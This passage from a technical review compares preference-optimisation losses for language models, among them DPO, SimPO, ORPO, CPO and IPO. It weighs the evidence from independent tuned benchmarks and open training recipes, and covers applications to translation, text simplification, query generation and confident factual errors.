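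## Comparisons in which every loss is tuned equally

The researchers who proposed each loss reported most of the gains described so far. Meng and colleagues, for example, call SimPO's lead over existing losses consistent and significant. Independent groups have since compared many of these losses on the same data and starting models. In the most thorough comparison, careful tuning removes most of the new losses' lead over DPO. Length normalisation has the best independent support of the proposed changes, but the evidence for it is mixed.

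### How a loss's own comparison can mislead

Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that DPO appeared in May 2023, but developers needed until about the autumn to find data and settings that made it work. A new loss can therefore beat DPO simply because its developers searched harder for good settings.

If Meng and colleagues ran every hyperparameter combination they considered, they tried 48 for SimPO and 12 for DPO. If the scores differed only by random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 48 would score about 0.6 points higher, on average, than the best of 12, which is too little to explain a lead of 4 points. The greater danger is that a narrow search misses the range of $\beta$ in which DPO works best.

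The ranking of methods can also depend on the starting model. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), SimPO had the lowest average score of six methods on SmolLM-3B (4.59, against DPO's 4.70) and the highest on Llama-3.2-3B (6.62, against DPO's 6.45). ORPO tied with DPO on SmolLM, but its score on Llama collapsed to 2.12, from 6.33 before training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that ORPO did best on average when training started from two base models, but that there was no clear winner when training started from their chat versions.

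Most comparisons train each model only once. The standard errors on AlpacaEval 2 reflect its limited number of questions, but not how much a model's score varies between training runs with different random seeds.

The judge and the length correction matter as well. *RainbowPO* trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one epoch with DPO and with SimPO, then scored both models on AlpacaEval 2 in four ways:

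| Judge | SimPO's lead, length-controlled | SimPO's lead, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10.0 points | 3.8 points |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 6.5 points | 0.2 points |

The two models are the same throughout. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) also reported Arena-Hard results that differed markedly from Meng and colleagues' and attributed the gap to a different judge.

### Eight losses under one protocol

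*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to remove these problems. It compares four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four pointwise ones (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). ASFT, or aligned supervised fine-tuning, uses the same odds as ORPO but optimises them separately for each answer.

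Like ORPO, ASFT normally combines fine-tuning and preference optimisation in one stage. To compare all eight losses under the same conditions, Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the fine-tuning into a separate first stage and kept only the preference part of each loss. They also gave ORPO and ASFT a $\beta$ that scales the score, as in DPO.

With Llama 3.1 8B and UltraFeedback, one-stage ORPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8%. Fine-tuning first and then using only ORPO's contrastive term raised this to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. Keeping the likelihood term in the second stage gave a win rate of only 13.4%, which agrees with Meng and colleagues' finding that a likelihood term can hurt open-ended chat. Tuning $\beta$ added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT in the main 8B setup.

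The main chat experiments used Llama models fine-tuned on UltraChat and then trained on UltraFeedback pairs. Each loss was tuned over at least six values of $\beta$ and up to four learning rates. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models and pairs of worked solutions, with wider ranges of $\beta$. The experiments on Llama and Mistral models took about 651 GPU-days.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, win rates on Arena-Hard and average accuracy on six mathematics tests, all in per cent. The ± figures are standard errors for AlpacaEval 2 and standard deviations over four seeds for mathematics. The Arena-Hard intervals are about ±2 points.

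| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 5.0 ± 0.3 | 10.3 ± 0.5 | 2.6 | 22.2 ± 0.2 | 24.0 ± 0.1 |
| **Pairwise** | | | | | |
| DPO | 11.4 ± 0.6 | 26.8 ± 0.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 ± 0.3 | 32.8 ± 0.4 |
| IPO | 11.2 ± 0.6 | 28.2 ± 0.8 | 19.1 | 30.0 ± 0.4 | 32.3 ± 0.3 |
| SimPO | 10.6 ± 0.4 | 27.7 ± 0.8 | 21.5 | 28.9 ± 0.4 | 31.5 ± 0.1 |
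| ORPO | 10.7 ± 0.5 | 28.3 ± 0.7 | 20.9 | 29.7 ± 0.1 | 32.8 ± 0.7 |
| **Pointwise** | | | | | |
| APO-Zero | 10.4 ± 0.5 | 23.2 ± 0.8 | 17.3 | 28.4 ± 0.2 | 30.8 ± 0.1 |
| NCA | 10.3 ± 0.5 | 23.2 ± 0.8 | 15.1 | 28.6 ± 0.3 | 30.8 ± 0.2 |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6 ± 0.6 | 23.2 ± 0.8 | 15.2 | 29.4 ± 0.4 | 31.0 ± 0.3 |
| ASFT | 10.6 ± 0.6 | 20.8 ± 0.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 ± 0.3 | 30.8 ± 0.1 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, every loss performs about as well as DPO or worse. ORPO, IPO and SimPO scored slightly higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 at 8B, but by no more than 1.4 points, which is within the uncertainty. In mathematics, SimPO trailed DPO by 1.3 points at both model sizes.

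In the new comparison, SimPO led DPO in chat by 0.8 points, down from 3.8 points in Meng and colleagues' results for Llama-3-Base, which also used UltraChat and UltraFeedback. Both losses did better than before, but DPO gained more. Better tuning is a likely reason, as DPO's best $\beta$ at 8B was 0.003, far below the original default of 0.1. The slightly newer Llama model may also have contributed.

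The table shows the best run for each loss, chosen on the same benchmark that supplies the scores, so luck inflates them. Averaging each loss's three best AlpacaEval 2 runs at 8B gives 26.2% for DPO, 27.1% for IPO, 27.0% for SimPO and 25.7% for ORPO. ORPO drops from first place to last among the pairwise losses, so its lead depended on one unusually good setting.

The tuning was not perfectly equal either. At 8B, SimPO had only seven runs, with one learning rate and a fixed ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$, while DPO had 18 and NCA 36, so SimPO might have gained from a wider search. The comparison also leaves out CPO. By design, its main experiments use no likelihood term in the preference stage, so they don't test that fix.

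### Pairwise against pointwise losses

The clearest difference at 8B is between pairwise and pointwise losses. The pairwise losses averaged 27.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and the pointwise losses 22.6%, and every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on both chat benchmarks. None of the 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four would give a larger difference, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. At 3B, the difference on AlpacaEval 2 was only 0.5 points, with a p-value of 0.057.

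ORPO and ASFT are the cleanest test because they score each answer the same way and differ only in how the loss uses that score. With 8B models, ORPO beat ASFT by 7.4 points on both benchmarks. DPO and ORPO use quite different scores but the same kind of pairwise comparison, and their results were close.

The result also challenges the earlier evidence that NCA outperforms DPO in mathematics. Gorbatovski and colleagues used mathematics pairs from the same collection as the NCA experiments. With both losses tuned, DPO beat NCA by 1.6 points at 7B and 2.0 at 14B.

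But a poor score can matter more than the type of loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested replacing DPO's implicit reward with $-\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, which comes from a different version of the KL penalty. At 14B, this lowered the pairwise loss's average in mathematics from 32.8% to 28.4%. Switching from a pairwise to a pointwise loss with the new score lowered the average by only another 0.9 points.

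The range of learning rates searched may also have put the pointwise losses at a disadvantage. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at 8B with the lowest rate tried, $3\times10^{-7}$, so a lower one might have helped them. DPO and IPO did best with the highest rate, $10^{-6}$, so a higher one might have helped them too. In mathematics, the seeds appear to vary only the sampling of answers, because the untrained base model's scores vary by a similar amount. The small deviations therefore don't show how much a second training run would change the results.

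### The cost of controlling each score's level

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the difference to prompt-specific bias, meaning that all the answers to one prompt tend to score higher than the answers to another. This bias doesn't affect which answer to a given prompt is better. It has no effect on pairwise losses, but pointwise losses push the model to change it.

Suppose a model gives the preferred answer a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. The pairwise loss $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$ is 0.13. If both scores drop by 2, to 1 and −1, this loss stays the same because the difference between them is still 2. ASFT's pointwise loss, $-\log\sigma(r_w)-\log\sigma(-r_l)$, falls from 1.36 to 0.63.

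In general, adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ to both scores changes the loss by

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial r_w}+\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial r_l}\right)$$

For any loss that depends only on $r_w-r_l$, the derivatives with respect to $r_w$ and $r_l$ cancel. They usually don't cancel for pointwise losses, so a model with limited capacity may use some of it to correct the overall level of each prompt's scores, leaving less for learning which answer is better.

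Pointwise losses are attractive mainly because their separate goals for the preferred and rejected answers are meant to stop the preferred answer from becoming less likely. But meeting those goals may compete with learning the ranking.

To test the idea, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained small neural networks on 2,000 artificial examples. Each example had one number for the prompt and one for each of two answers. In the biased version, they added 0.9 to both answers' numbers for half of the prompts. They varied the number of hidden units from one to eight and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

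All the losses ranked the answers equally well without the bias. When the bias was present, they performed similarly in the smallest networks, pairwise losses did better in networks with three hidden units, and all did well in the largest. The pointwise losses removed more of the bias from the scores.

The researchers see the same pattern in their language models. The 3B model may have too little capacity for the losses to perform differently on the chat data, while the 8B model is in the range where they do. Summarising Reddit posts is easier, and models trained with seven of the eight losses beat the reference summaries in 90–93% of comparisons. APO-Zero was highest at 92.6%, and ASFT was lowest at 87.2%.

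The theory is plausible but hard to test, because developers can't know beforehand whether a task is of medium difficulty for a given model. In the trained 8B chat models, rewards varied more between prompts under pairwise losses, as predicted, but the results for the 3B models were mixed. In mathematics, the advantage of pairwise losses grew from about 0.8 points at 7B to 1.5 at 14B. To test the theory, researchers would have to find a model large enough for the advantage to shrink again on the same task.

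### Twenty variants with default settings

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, used the same code, data, optimiser and learning rate for every loss, but did not tune each one. Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each, on pairs built from the model's own answers to the GSM8K training problems. For each alternative, Li ran Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances. Because there were 19 tests, Li applied a Bonferroni correction, which lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026.

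These are the six highest-scoring alternatives, with DPO and the lowest-scoring loss for comparison. DPOP is presumably DPO-Positive.

| Loss | GSM8K accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% ± 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% ± 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6% ± 1.5 | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4% ± 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2% ± 1.6 | +2.4 | 0.093 |
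| CPO | 51.4% ± 1.6 | +1.7 | 0.219 |
| DPO | 49.8% ± 2.3 | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2% ± 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

No alternative was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li takes this as evidence that changing the loss brings negligible gains.

However, the study could not reliably detect small gains. It claims an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point, but ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not statistically significant. A standard calculation using five runs per loss, DPO's observed spread and the corrected significance threshold gives an 80% chance only for differences of about 7 or 8 points. The lack of a significant winner therefore doesn't show that the losses perform equally.

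The spread between runs is uncertain because Li found a bug that had stopped the random seed from changing the order of the training data. According to the appendix, 12 of the 20 losses had identical final loss values in all five runs, yet the results list a nonzero spread in accuracy for every one. After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods three times each. DPO averaged 49.1% with a standard deviation of only 0.6, and IPO scored higher in every run, averaging 52.2%.

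The ranking also suggests that protecting the preferred answer may help. Five of the top six alternatives do this through a likelihood term, a penalty or a separate goal, and they averaged 3 points more than DPO. Plain fine-tuning scored 54.4% in the three-run experiment, above all the preference losses. These results fit the theory that displacement is harmful when only a few answers are correct. The ranking is weak evidence, though, because the losses were grouped after the results were known, and other losses with separate goals did less well. GSM8K can reveal harmful displacement, but not whether a loss makes open-ended answers too long or weakens refusals.

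SimPO's poor result is weak evidence of how it performs with the settings its developers use. Li set $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, so the target margin per token, $\gamma/\beta$, was 5. The highest target margin Meng and colleagues chose was 0.8. To reach Li's target, the preferred answer's tokens would have to be on average 148 times as likely as the rejected answer's. The factor that scales the gradient would barely shrink as the gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities grew.

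### Do the rankings reverse in larger models?

Li also compared methods at four model sizes, from 0.5B to 7B. SimPO was the worst of the five offline methods at 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B but the best at 7B. Fine-tuning ranked first at 1.5B and 3B but last at 7B. Li attributes the reversal to model size.

Much of the result depends on whether the test uses the strict score, which accepts only the expected answer format, or the flexible score, which also accepts others. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on answers labelled individually as good or bad.

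| Method at 7B | Strict accuracy | Flexible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 76.4% | 80.3% |

SimPO leads under the strict rule but comes fourth under the flexible one, 4 points behind DPO. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal. The 7B runs also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters. Using LoRA instead of full training made little difference at 3B, but Li did not test full training at 7B. Because of the seed bug, repeated 7B runs were identical, so each result amounts to a single run.

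Li ranks developers' choices by their effect on GSM8K accuracy: about 50 points for model size, 10 for the general type of training, 9 for generating new answers during training instead of using a fixed dataset, and 1 for the loss. The 9-point figure comes from the 1.5B model, where a form of reinforcement learning reached 58.0% and DPO reached 49.1%.

The ranking of these effects is believable, but their estimated sizes are rough. The estimate of 1 point for the choice of loss is too low, because DPO, IPO and KTO differed by 1.2 points at 1.5B parameters before the bug fix and by 3.2 points after it. Formatting also distorts the estimated effect of model size, since the untrained 3B model scored 10.7% under the strict scoring rule and 62.9% under the flexible one.

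### Adding the improvements one at a time

*RainbowPO* offers evidence on the other side, that some changes to DPO help and can be combined. It starts from DPO and tests one component at a time on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the model's own answers to UltraFeedback prompts and ArmoRM as the labeller. One of its components is a mixture of DPO's reference model and SimPO's fixed margin. With $\Delta$ as the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token, the loss is

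$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_\theta-\alpha\beta\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}-(1-\alpha)\gamma\big)$$

At $\alpha=0$ the loss is SimPO, and at $\alpha=1$ it is DPO with length normalisation. Another component, contextual scaling, multiplies the reward gap by a factor based on how uncertain the reference model is about the tokens in the two answers. Rejection sampling changes the data by selecting answers that a better model would be more likely to write.

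The table shows the change in length-controlled win rate, in percentage points, after three epochs of training. DPO scored 41.9% and DPO with length normalisation scored 44.3%.

| Component | Added to DPO | Added to length-normalised DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | +2.4 | – |
| Mixed reference | −1.7 | +3.2 |
| Contextual scaling | −0.7 | +1.7 |
| Rejection sampling | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| Target margin | −0.2 | −1.5 |
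| IPO's squared loss | −2.4 | – |
| Likelihood term | – | −4.4 |

Each win rate has a standard error of about 0.75 points, so several of these changes could be noise. The results nevertheless agree with earlier evidence that a fixed margin adds little to DPO and that a likelihood term can lower chat scores.

The full method combines length normalisation, the mixed reference and contextual scaling with a change to the learning-rate warm-up. It reached 51.7%, compared with 43.7% for DPO and 48.4% for SimPO after further tuning. Removing length normalisation lowered the score by 6 points, more than removing either the mixed reference or contextual scaling. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge, the full method still led DPO by 3.8 points.

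However, the search favours the combination. To limit the number of runs, *RainbowPO* tunes each new component while keeping earlier settings fixed, so the method receives more tuning with each addition. It also chooses settings using AlpacaEval 2, the same benchmark it uses for the final scores. Further tuning of plain DPO raised its win rate from 41.9% to 43.7%, leaving length normalisation only 0.6 points ahead.

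After one epoch, the full method and SimPO were nearly equal, at 48.1% and 48.0%. The larger lead appeared only with longer training. These experiments are good evidence for length normalisation on this model and benchmark, but weaker evidence for the full combination. Gorbatovski and colleagues found no general advantage for length-normalised losses when they started from base models and tuned DPO over a wide range.

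### What open post-training projects chose

Developers who publish their full training recipes have mostly kept DPO and added length normalisation. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open family of chat models, includes an influential comparison. The developers trained an early fine-tuned model on UltraFeedback and averaged the results over their own set of benchmarks. They also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method.

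| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 55.7 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Length-normalised DPO was chosen because it was the only method to beat the starting model, and because it was simpler and faster than PPO. But its average score over six runs was 54.1, below that of the single DPO run. Its best run trained for one epoch. With the same settings and three epochs, which the DPO run also used, it scored 53.4. The comparison therefore supports the chosen recipe more than the claim that length normalisation is better in general.

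The final recipe used $\beta=5$. For a 305-token answer, dividing by length makes this equivalent to a $\beta$ of about 0.016 on the total log-probability, which is much closer to Gorbatovski and colleagues' best values for DPO than to the old default of 0.1. Part of the benefit may come from this weaker constraint to stay close to the reference model.

Other training choices had effects of similar size. With the final data, changing only the learning rate raised the 70B model's average score from 71.1 to 74.4. Replacing UltraFeedback with the project's own preference data added 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 for the 70B model.

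*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tests SimPO somewhat more fairly. It trained the fine-tuned 8B Tülu 3 model to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. SimPO, tried with four combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 62.4, and DPO raised it to 63.4. Most of the 1-point difference came from AlpacaEval 2, where SimPO is usually strong but here scored 28.4 to DPO's 36.1.

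*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later open model family, also uses length-normalised DPO and cites the Tülu 3 work for it. Its developers kept $\beta$ at 5 for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and varied only the learning rate and the amount of preference data. They tuned how far to train because performance rose with more training up to a point that depended on the task, then fell.

This choice has spread beyond the two projects. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) follows the Tülu 3 recommendation in a comparison of datasets across eight open models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) also follows it, for a 1-billion-parameter model, and cites the Tülu 3 work as evidence that the normalised loss outperforms the original. Raheja and Pochhi, by contrast, recommend SimPO as the default for most developers. The open projects' preference for length-normalised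 DPO is useful evidence that it works in practice, but their choices are not independent confirmations, because the later projects largely inherited theirs from the small comparison in *Tulu 3*.

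## Whether the fixes carry over to other tasks and training setups

CPO helps in translation and mostly preserves a model's mathematical ability, but it does poorly in open-ended chat. SimPO does well there, but the model loses some of its mathematical ability. Researchers who apply either loss to a new task usually modify it and often don't compare their version with plain DPO, so a good result on a new task is weak evidence for the original loss.

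### CPO in open-ended chat

Xu and colleagues built CPO for translation, where each sentence has a limited range of good answers. Meng and colleagues included it in their chat experiments. These are the results on AlpacaEval 2, with average answer lengths in characters:

| Setup | Length-controlled win rate: DPO / CPO / SimPO | Uncorrected win rate: DPO / CPO / SimPO | Answer length: DPO / CPO / SimPO |
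|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1% / 9.8% / 21.5% | 12.5% / 8.9% / 20.8% | 1,477 / 1,827 / 1,868 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8% / 23.8% / 32.1% | 24.9% / 28.8% / 34.8% | 1,808 / 3,245 / 2,193 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2% / 12.3% / 22.0% | 15.5% / 13.7% / 20.3% | 1,585 / 2,495 / 1,795 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3% / 28.9% / 44.7% | 37.9% / 32.2% / 40.5% | 1,883 / 2,166 / 1,825 |

CPO improved on the starting model every time, but its length-controlled win rate was 3 to 11 points below DPO's. For Llama-3-Base, Meng and colleagues report CPO's rate as 12.3% in their detailed results and 10.8% in their summary, where the rows for three losses seem to have been mixed up. Both figures are well below DPO's, but 12.3% is more plausible because it comes with a higher uncorrected win rate, as one would expect from CPO's long answers.

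On Mistral-Instruct, CPO beat DPO before the length correction but lost to DPO after it. Long answers may also explain why CPO beat SimPO on Arena-Hard in this setup.

CPO's answers were longer than DPO's in all four setups, by 15% to 79%. CPO compares total log-probabilities without a reference model or length normalisation, so pairs whose preferred answer is longer can dominate its contrastive term. This can do less harm in translation, where the source sentence largely determines the length of the output.

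The test was not entirely fair to CPO. Meng and colleagues tried three values of $\beta$ but kept the weight of the likelihood term, $\lambda$, at 1, whereas they tried four weights for ORPO and SLiC-HF, which also have a likelihood term. Adding such a term to SimPO lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score by 12 points, so a smaller $\lambda$ might have helped CPO. The results show that CPO's default weighting works poorly for chat, but not how well a tuned version would do.

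### Mathematics after chat training

The ranking changes on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Meng and colleagues ran this test on the same chat models, without any further training in mathematics:

| Setup | Before | DPO | SimPO | CPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1% | 21.8% | 22.2% | 33.1% | 42.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5% | 40.3% | 35.3% | 38.7% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3% | 38.7% | 31.5% | 46.9% | 50.0% |
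| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 67.4% | 64.6% |

SimPO lowered accuracy in all four setups, by 5 to 18 points. DPO lowered it by 6 to 19 points in three setups and left it almost unchanged in the fourth. CPO never lowered it by more than 2 points, and raised it by 5 on Mistral-Base.

Likelihood displacement is one possible explanation. Meng and colleagues cite Pal and colleagues' example of a pair that differs in one token, "2 + 2 = 4" against "2 + 2 = 5", where lowering the preferred answer's probability does direct harm. But a likelihood term doesn't guarantee protection. RRHF, a length-normalised ranking loss with a likelihood term, brought Mistral-Base down to 4.8%. The term isn't always necessary either, since KTO has none and raised the same model to 38.5%. Meng and colleagues also suspect the choice of training data, the hyperparameters and a mismatch between the prompt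 formats used in training and testing.

The learning rate accounts for some of the damage. After users complained that the published SimPO models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge, Meng and colleagues retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at several rates. Lower rates preserved more of the model's other abilities but slightly lowered its chat scores. In the main experiments, SimPO's two largest drops on GSM8K also came at the two highest rates, but both of those models were Llamas, so the model family could also be a factor.

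These models lost mathematical ability while training on chat data, so the loss doesn't show how well they would learn from mathematical data. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained models on pairs of worked solutions, SimPO improved the models' accuracy by about 7 points, slightly less than DPO did. SimPO can therefore be used for reasoning, but developers who train on general chat data should test for side effects.

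### Learning from corrected translations

Translation companies often have people correct a machine's output before publishing it. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, treat each correction as a preference pair, with the corrected text preferred and the machine's version rejected. The editor made the change to improve the text, so the label should be more reliable than a choice between two finished translations.

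They combined CPO's likelihood term with IPO's squared loss:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\left(\delta_\theta-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

As before, $\delta_\theta$ and $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the log-probability gaps of the model and the reference. They chose IPO because each pair has a single, certain label. Unlike CPO, their loss keeps the reference model. They computed its probabilities once before training, which took little compute.

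They trained TowerBase, a multilingual model, on 7,000 English-German and 9,290 English-Russian corrections. These are its scores on XCOMET-XXL, without human references:

| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| Fine-tuning on the corrected texts | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| IPO | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| IPO with a likelihood term | 97.51 | 93.73 |
| Fine-tuning, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |
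| Fine-tuning, then IPO with a likelihood term | 97.57 | 94.76 |

IPO alone failed on Russian for two reasons largely unrelated to displacement. First, before training, TowerBase often translated the instruction into Russian and ignored the source text. Learning which of two proper translations is better does not teach a model to stop doing that. Second, the editors had left 56.7% of the Russian examples unchanged. The two answers in such a pair are identical, so their gradients cancel and the model learns nothing from the contrastive term, though it can still learn from the text through the likelihood term.

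Once fine-tuning had taught the model the task, IPO worked without a likelihood term. Adding one improved results significantly further for Russian but not for German. Scores on MetricX, a separate neural metric, showed the same pattern. Agrawal and colleagues had also found that fine-tuning before DPO worked about as well as adding a likelihood term to DPO. The term may therefore matter most when a model has not learned the task before preference training.

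Berger and colleagues did not run plain DPO or the original CPO, so their results support combining imitation with contrast more than they support CPO's particular formula. They also used a smaller version of XCOMET to decide when to stop training, which may have inflated the XCOMET scores.

### Choosing between valid terms

Company terminology is a harder test because the rejected word is often a valid translation in another context. One company's dictionary lists 27 German translations of "transfer", for senses such as moving goods, sending data and forwarding a call. In *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits*, Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025) collected 123,518 cases in which an editor had replaced one dictionary term with another. A model fine-tuned on these corrections chose a dictionary term 94.4% of the time, but the right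 one only 53.7% of the time.

To improve on that, they changed the earlier loss in three ways. They dropped the reference model, since its terminology was the behaviour they wanted to change. They replaced the squared error with a penalty that grows linearly once the error exceeds 1, because the squared term had outweighed the likelihood term whenever a pair was far from its target. They also added versions of both loss terms that look only at the tokens of the disputed word.

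| Further training | Term accuracy | COMET (translation quality) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 83.14 |
| Likelihood, disputed terms only | 56.1% | 82.74 |
| Likelihood, full text and terms | 55.8% | 83.01 |
| Likelihood and preference, full text | 54.6% | 82.65 |
| Likelihood and preference, terms only | 55.9% | 82.62 |
| Likelihood on full text, preference on terms | 55.6% | 83.15 |
| All four terms | 56.3% | 83.03 |

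Term accuracy rose significantly only in the last two rows, and COMET did not fall significantly in either. But extra fine-tuning without a preference term reached 55.8% to 56.1%, so the contrast between right and wrong terms added at most half a point. The last three rows are also harder to compare with the others because their likelihood terms had ten times the usual weight.

Contrasting only the disputed words resembles Yuan and colleagues' proposal to compare only the words that differ between two answers. This should avoid unwanted changes to the probabilities of words that both answers share. In the table, quality held up when the preference term covered only the disputed words and the likelihood term covered the full text. It fell when both terms covered the full text, but the difference in weighting could also explain this. Berger and colleagues suspect that forcing the model to separate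 near-synonyms disturbs its choice of words elsewhere, so it needs continued fine-tuning on whole sentences.

### Text simplification and search queries

Wu, Arase and Nagata (2025), in *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification*, trained small models to simplify text for language learners according to a policy, such as replacing hard words while leaving the sentence structure alone. Four models wrote candidate simplifications. The largest of them, Qwen3-32B, also judged which candidates followed the policy best and worst, and it showed no consistent preference for its own. Two simplifications of one sentence can be almost equally good, so Wu and colleagues used a variant of CPO that punishes near-misses less, and added SimPO's length normalisation and target margin:

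$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_w-\tau\,\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_l-\gamma\right)-\alpha\log\pi_w$$

The factor $\tau$, between 0 and 1, weakens the push on a rejected answer that closely resembles the preferred one. The other settings were $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma=1.5$ and $\alpha=1$.

With these settings, the training is mostly imitation. The target margin per token, $\gamma/\beta$, is 15, which no realistic pair can reach, so the logistic factor stays near 0.8 throughout training. Even if the code averages the likelihood term over tokens, the push on the preferred answer is about 13 times the push on a rejected answer of the same length. The ratio is higher if $\tau$ is below 1 or the likelihood term is summed.

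The results fit this calculation. On Turk, a test of simplifying vocabulary, training raised Llama-3.1-8B from 39.2 to 43.7 on SARI, which scores the words a system keeps, adds and deletes. GPT-5's best score was 42.2. But Wu and colleagues got about the same SARI scores by fine-tuning models only on the preferred simplifications. The full loss had a modest advantage on LENS, a metric trained on human ratings of overall quality, and a clearer advantage on whole documents. The main comparisons did not include DPO or unmodified CPO.

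The scores depended on how the pairs were chosen. When the judge worked without detailed criteria, word alignments and grammatical analyses, LENS scores fell by about 2 points. Picking the pairs with a metric related to LENS, instead of the judge, raised the Llama model's LENS score from 70.2 to 73.0 but lowered its SARI score by 2 points. As in CPO's translation experiments, a model trained on pairs picked with a metric does especially well on related metrics. The trained models also beat their untrained versions on public-administration texts, which the test's usual Wikipedia sentences don't cover, so they had learned more than the style of one source.

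*InPars+* (Krastev, Hamar and colleagues, 2025) used CPO, with its loss unchanged, to train a model to write search queries. Developers use such synthetic queries to train search systems when they have few real ones, but earlier pipelines discarded 90% of the queries they generated. Krastev and colleagues adapted CPO's original method of building preference pairs. For each passage, they took one query written by a person, one by a 70-billion-parameter teacher model and one by the 8-billion-parameter model they wanted to train. They scored all three for relevance to the passage, then used the best as the preferred query and the worst as the rejected one.

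The trained model reportedly reduced the need for filtering and improved retrieval. Part of the relevance score counts words shared with the passage, so it can favour queries that merely copy the text. Extreme scores were screened out to limit this.

### Confident wrong answers

Preference training can also make a model more confident in false answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked models 22,267 short factual questions and measured the confidence of each answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its confidence was at least 0.95. SimPO acts directly on this measure, because its implicit reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the confidence.

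Their theoretical argument starts with a preference pair about a fact that the reference model does not know, so that its log-probability gap is near zero. If $\Delta$ is the growth of the gap during training, DPO's loss changes with it at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial\Delta}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)<0$$

The rate is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. Huang and colleagues conclude that training drives the most likely first token further ahead of the second most likely until the model's uncertainty disappears. They extend the argument to SimPO, whose target margin keeps the push strong even after the two answers tie. With $\gamma=1$, the factor at a tie is 0.73 instead of 0.5.

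The formula is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The gap can widen because the rejected answer becomes less likely, without the model becoming more confident. In the invented pair from earlier, SimPO's loss falls while the model's confidence in the preferred answer drops from 0.14 to 0.11. The argument also concerns pairs in the training data, whereas the factual questions are new to the model. How training on the pairs affects its confidence elsewhere has to be measured.

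Huang and colleagues' largest figures, a 10-fold to 35-fold rise in confident errors, come from comparing base models with finished chat models, so they include the effects of all of post-training. The prompt format also contributes to the rise. Llama-3-8B's chat version made 637 confident errors with its usual chat format and 108 without it, while the base model made 18.

The published stages of Tülu 3 give a better view of what preference training adds:

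| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% |
| Fine-tuning | 258 | 8% |
| Preference training | 621 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 13% |

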